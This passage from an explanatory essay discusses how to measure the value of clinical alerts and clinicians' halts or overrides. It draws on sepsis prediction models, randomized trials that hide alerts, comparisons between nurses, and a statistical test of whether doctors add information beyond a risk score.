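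The point at which a patient meets the definition of sepsis matters too. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition. When the second version of Epic's sepsis model warned in advance, the median warning came two hours before onset, which may be well after a doctor would have acted. The first version did worse in two emergency departments in 2023, where the median warning came at onset, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

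Doctors would seldom dismiss an alert that appears after they have already reached the same conclusion. A log of overrides would show high agreement, so a hospital might keep this alert and drop one that warned earlier, when doctors were still inclined to disagree.

### Comparing supervisors who halt at different rates

Differences between supervisors, which earlier appeared as noise, can help reveal hidden danger. Suppose a rota determines which nurse looks after each patient with condition A, and one nurse halts 90 per cent of episodes while another halts 60 per cent. Their patients are equally ill on average, so any difference in harm must come from the nurses. Dividing the difference in harm by the difference in halt rates gives the harm that each extra halt prevents.

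| | Halt rates of the two nurses | Patients harmed | Harm prevented per extra halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Condition A** | 90% and 60% | 5.8% and 17.2% | 0.38 |
| **Condition B** | 50% and 20% | 5.3% and 8.1% | 0.095 |

An extra halt prevents four times as much harm in condition A as in condition B, so the comparison restores the correct ranking. If we draw a straight line through the two nurses' results and extend it to a halt rate of zero, we also recover the original dangers of 40 and 10 per cent. Detecting the gap reliably would take about 120 episodes per nurse in condition A and about 1,200 in condition B.

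The method works only if patients are assigned to nurses almost at random. Many wards give the sickest patients to the most experienced nurses, so the analyst would have to find shifts where this didn't happen. The nurses must also differ only in how readily they halt the process. If the nurse who halts it less often is better at recognising danger, her patients may come to no more harm than her colleague's, and the condition will look harmless.

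Even when both assumptions hold, the comparison covers only the episodes on which the nurses disagree. Nobody learns what would have happened in the episodes that every nurse halts, which are probably the most dangerous. Using the straight line means assuming that those halts prevent no more harm than the disputed ones, so the result will tend to understate the danger.

An alert's cutoff can provide a similar comparison, because patients just above and just below it should be nearly identical, provided that nobody manipulates the scores and nothing else changes at that point. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Gallo and colleagues of a score that predicts deterioration. A score above the cutoff prompted a nurse and a physician to meet about the patient. At the cutoff, the alert and meeting reduced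 escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points. This estimate applies only to patients near the cutoff. Staff also decide whether to escalate care, and the meeting, as well as the patient's condition, may have influenced their decisions.

### Hiding some alerts at random

A hospital can show an alarm for some patients and hide it for others at random, then compare what happens to them. Suppose that staff halt 90 per cent of episodes of condition A when they see the alarm and 50 per cent when they don't. Harm would occur in 5.8 per cent of episodes with the alarm shown and 21 per cent with it hidden, so retiring the alarm would raise the rate of harm by 15.2 percentage points. The hospital can measure this effect without estimating what would have happened in any single episode.

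Epic told Becker's in response to the Michigan study that other organizations had found benefits from the same model in different workflows. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, a randomized trial by Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues in an emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland, provides the strongest evidence of benefit from an Epic sepsis warning. The final analysis included 285 patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the warning and 313 whose warning the software silenced, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. Over 28 days, patients spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital with the warning, compared with 22.5 days without it.

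This is consistent with the Michigan result. A doctor can suspect sepsis and order a blood culture, then get called to another patient before starting treatment. A warning that tells her nothing new can still get the antibiotics to the patient sooner, especially if it also reaches a pharmacist who can prepare them. The trial measured the effect of the whole arrangement, so it cannot show how much the score contributed. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that the trial ended early because the arrangement seemed to be working (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). Trials that stop early for that reason tend to overestimate the benefit.

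Other randomized trials have shown smaller effects or none. According to the systematic review that criticised the TREWS study, a sepsis alert at a Thai hospital raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 per cent. Scott and colleagues turned on septic shock alerts at different sites in a random order. The rate of early treatment was 39.0 per cent in one condition and 38.9 per cent in the other, and the alerts had no material effect on shock.

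Randomization removes the doubt about which patients got the alert, but some assumptions remain. Staff who see alerts for some patients may become more watchful with all of them, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Or they may treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, which would exaggerate it. Researchers must also avoid choosing patients for the analysis by anything the alert could change. If an alert leads doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, more mild cases will meet the definition of sepsis in the group with alerts, so that group will appear to do better.

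Hiding an alarm is ethical only when there is real doubt about its value. In the example, 15 more patients in every 100 would be harmed in the group without the alarm, and no ethics committee that knew this would allow the trial. Hospitals will therefore find it easiest to randomize alarms that seem unimportant, which is useful for deciding which ones to retire. But if condition A seems safe because staff keep rescuing its patients, a committee could approve the trial in the mistaken belief that the alarm is unimportant. Such a trial needs frequent checks on harm and a rule for stopping early.

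### Testing whether human decisions add information

Instead of measuring danger directly, researchers can ask whether supervisors know something about it that the machine doesn't. If they do, a log of their overrides contains information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data alone. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test for this. If people add nothing, then among patients with the same recorded data, the human decision should be unrelated to the outcome:

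outcome ⊥ decision | recorded data

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". The test pairs patients whose recorded data are identical or nearly so, and counts how many decisions turned out to be wrong. It then swaps the two decisions within each pair at random and counts again, a thousand times. If the real decisions have fewer errors than almost all the shuffled ones, the person making them must have used something outside the recorded data.

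Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The recorded data were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates the risk from such bleeding. An outcome counted as bad if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was then admitted within 30 days.

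The score did better than the doctors by ordinary measures. The doctors admitted 86 per cent of patients, including 99 per cent of those with a bad outcome, and were right 55 per cent of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught 98 per cent of the bad outcomes and been right 60 per cent of the time.

Yet the doctors knew things that the score left out. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, the doctors admitted only one patient and only one had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, they had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome, which would almost never happen by chance. They may, for example, have asked about blood-thinning drugs, which the score does not include. A hospital that replaced these doctors with the score because the score was more accurate would lose that information.

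The test assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, which Alur and colleagues call an important limitation. Admission could affect the outcome in their study, because a patient in hospital is more likely to receive treatment for bleeding than one at home. If this effect were the whole explanation, a doctor who admitted patients by tossing a coin would also seem to be an expert. Two features of the study make this less likely. A specialist usually decided on treatment, rather than the emergency doctor, and patients who went home too early were still counted if they came back.

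The assumption fails completely for halts, because a halt is meant to change the outcome. Suppose 60 per cent of the episodes a nurse halts would have ended in harm, compared with 3 per cent of those she lets run. If halting averts 95 per cent of the harm, 3 per cent of her halted episodes still end in harm, the same rate as the rest. The test would therefore show no expertise, even though the episodes she halted were twenty times as dangerous. If she were slightly less skilled, her halted episodes would end in harm less often than the others, and she would appear to be stopping the safe ones.

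*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) uses a study of college advisers to adapt the test to decisions meant to change outcomes. The adapted test measures whether an adviser's action is linked to a student's later results in a way the administrative data can't explain. Such a link suggests that advisers may be using other information to choose whom to help, but it could also arise because the help works, whoever receives it.

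It is better to test decisions to halt against evidence that the halt cannot change. When a nurse stops a pump because she suspects a blocked line, someone can inspect the line. A blood sample drawn before the halt can show whether the patient was already getting too much of the drug. Neither check shows how much harm would have followed without the halt, but each can confirm or refute the reason for halting, even if the patient recovers completely.
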